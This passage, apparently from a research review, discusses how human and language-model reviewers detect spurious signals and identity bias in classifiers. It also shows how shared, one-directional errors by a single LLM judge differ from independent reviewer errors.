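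Only the concept-based explanation helped participants detect that a model relied on a spurious signal, and only when they had received the warning and the signal was visible. This partly supports concept-based debiasing, but someone still has to put the right concept on the list. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray and "tag" is not on the list, the explanation cannot reveal it.

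Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations of faulty and sound models. The pixel-highlighting methods could make a model appear to rely on a spurious signal when it did not, so a reviewer who trusted them might try to repair a sound classifier.

People can find unexpected signals when asked about each feature separately. Wong and colleagues did not tell workers which patterns to expect, but the workers noticed that a chain-link fence counted towards "ballplayer" and water towards "snorkel". Adding fences or water to other photographs changed the classifier's predictions to these classes, which confirmed the dependence. Wong and colleagues had not planted any signals, so there is no way to tell how many others the workers missed.

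Wong and colleagues also inspected a toxicity classifier whose developers had tried to stop it from treating mentions of identity as toxic. They simplified its final layer and looked at the words that activated the remaining features. Identity-group words made up 43% of the words that counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the simplified classifier's prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases, and the original's in 62.2%. A reviewer who checked only whether identity-group words still counted as toxic would have approved the repair.

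### Random disagreement and shared error

If five reviewers each misjudge 20% of the concepts, their majority vote is wrong only 5.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all misjudge the same concepts. Asking a single language model five times helps little if it keeps making the same mistake, and it should not help at all with the deterministic setting that Enouen and Galhotra used for GPT-3.5-turbo.

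An error can also affect more classifiers when the same model reviews all of them. If 100 classifiers use the concept "kitchen" and a different person reviews each one, with a 20% chance of misjudging the concept, about 20 classifiers will get the wrong edit. If a single language model reviews all 100 with the same prompt, it will probably judge "kitchen" correctly for all of them or incorrectly for all of them.

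The measured errors of language models tend to go in one direction. In 84% of the disagreements between Qwen and the psychologists, Qwen had accepted a feature that the psychologists rejected. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored the same 1,200 texts, including on how well each text followed its instruction. For 176 texts, people saw a weak connection to the instruction and the judge saw a strong one. Many of these texts shared a pattern, such as defining "a belief" when the instruction was to explain one.

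A second language model may not be an independent check on the first. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, compared with an average of 0.74 between GPT-5-mini and people. The comparisons used different numbers of features, so the gap is only suggestive, but two models from the same company could easily make the same mistakes.

People share errors too. In the study by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, crowd workers voted to keep features that mixed gender with abuse, and more voters with the same instructions would probably have made the same choice. Reviewers with similar backgrounds may also overlook the same things, and all six students who tested CBDebug studied computer science.

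None of these studies measures whether reviewers' own prejudices affect which concepts they call discriminatory. Researchers could test this by giving the same concepts, such as "nurse" and "football", to people from different groups and to several language models, then checking whether the answers differ systematically. High agreement would not rule out bias, because reviewers can share a prejudice.

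Shared errors, however, are easier to find and correct than independent ones. Once the researchers in the study of 1,200 texts accounted for the repeated mismatch, agreement on following instructions came close to agreement on the other questions. A developer who uses one LLM judge for many classifiers could likewise check a sample of its decisions by hand, find a repeated mistake and change the prompt for all the classifiers, but no single change would correct independent mistakes by 100 reviewers.
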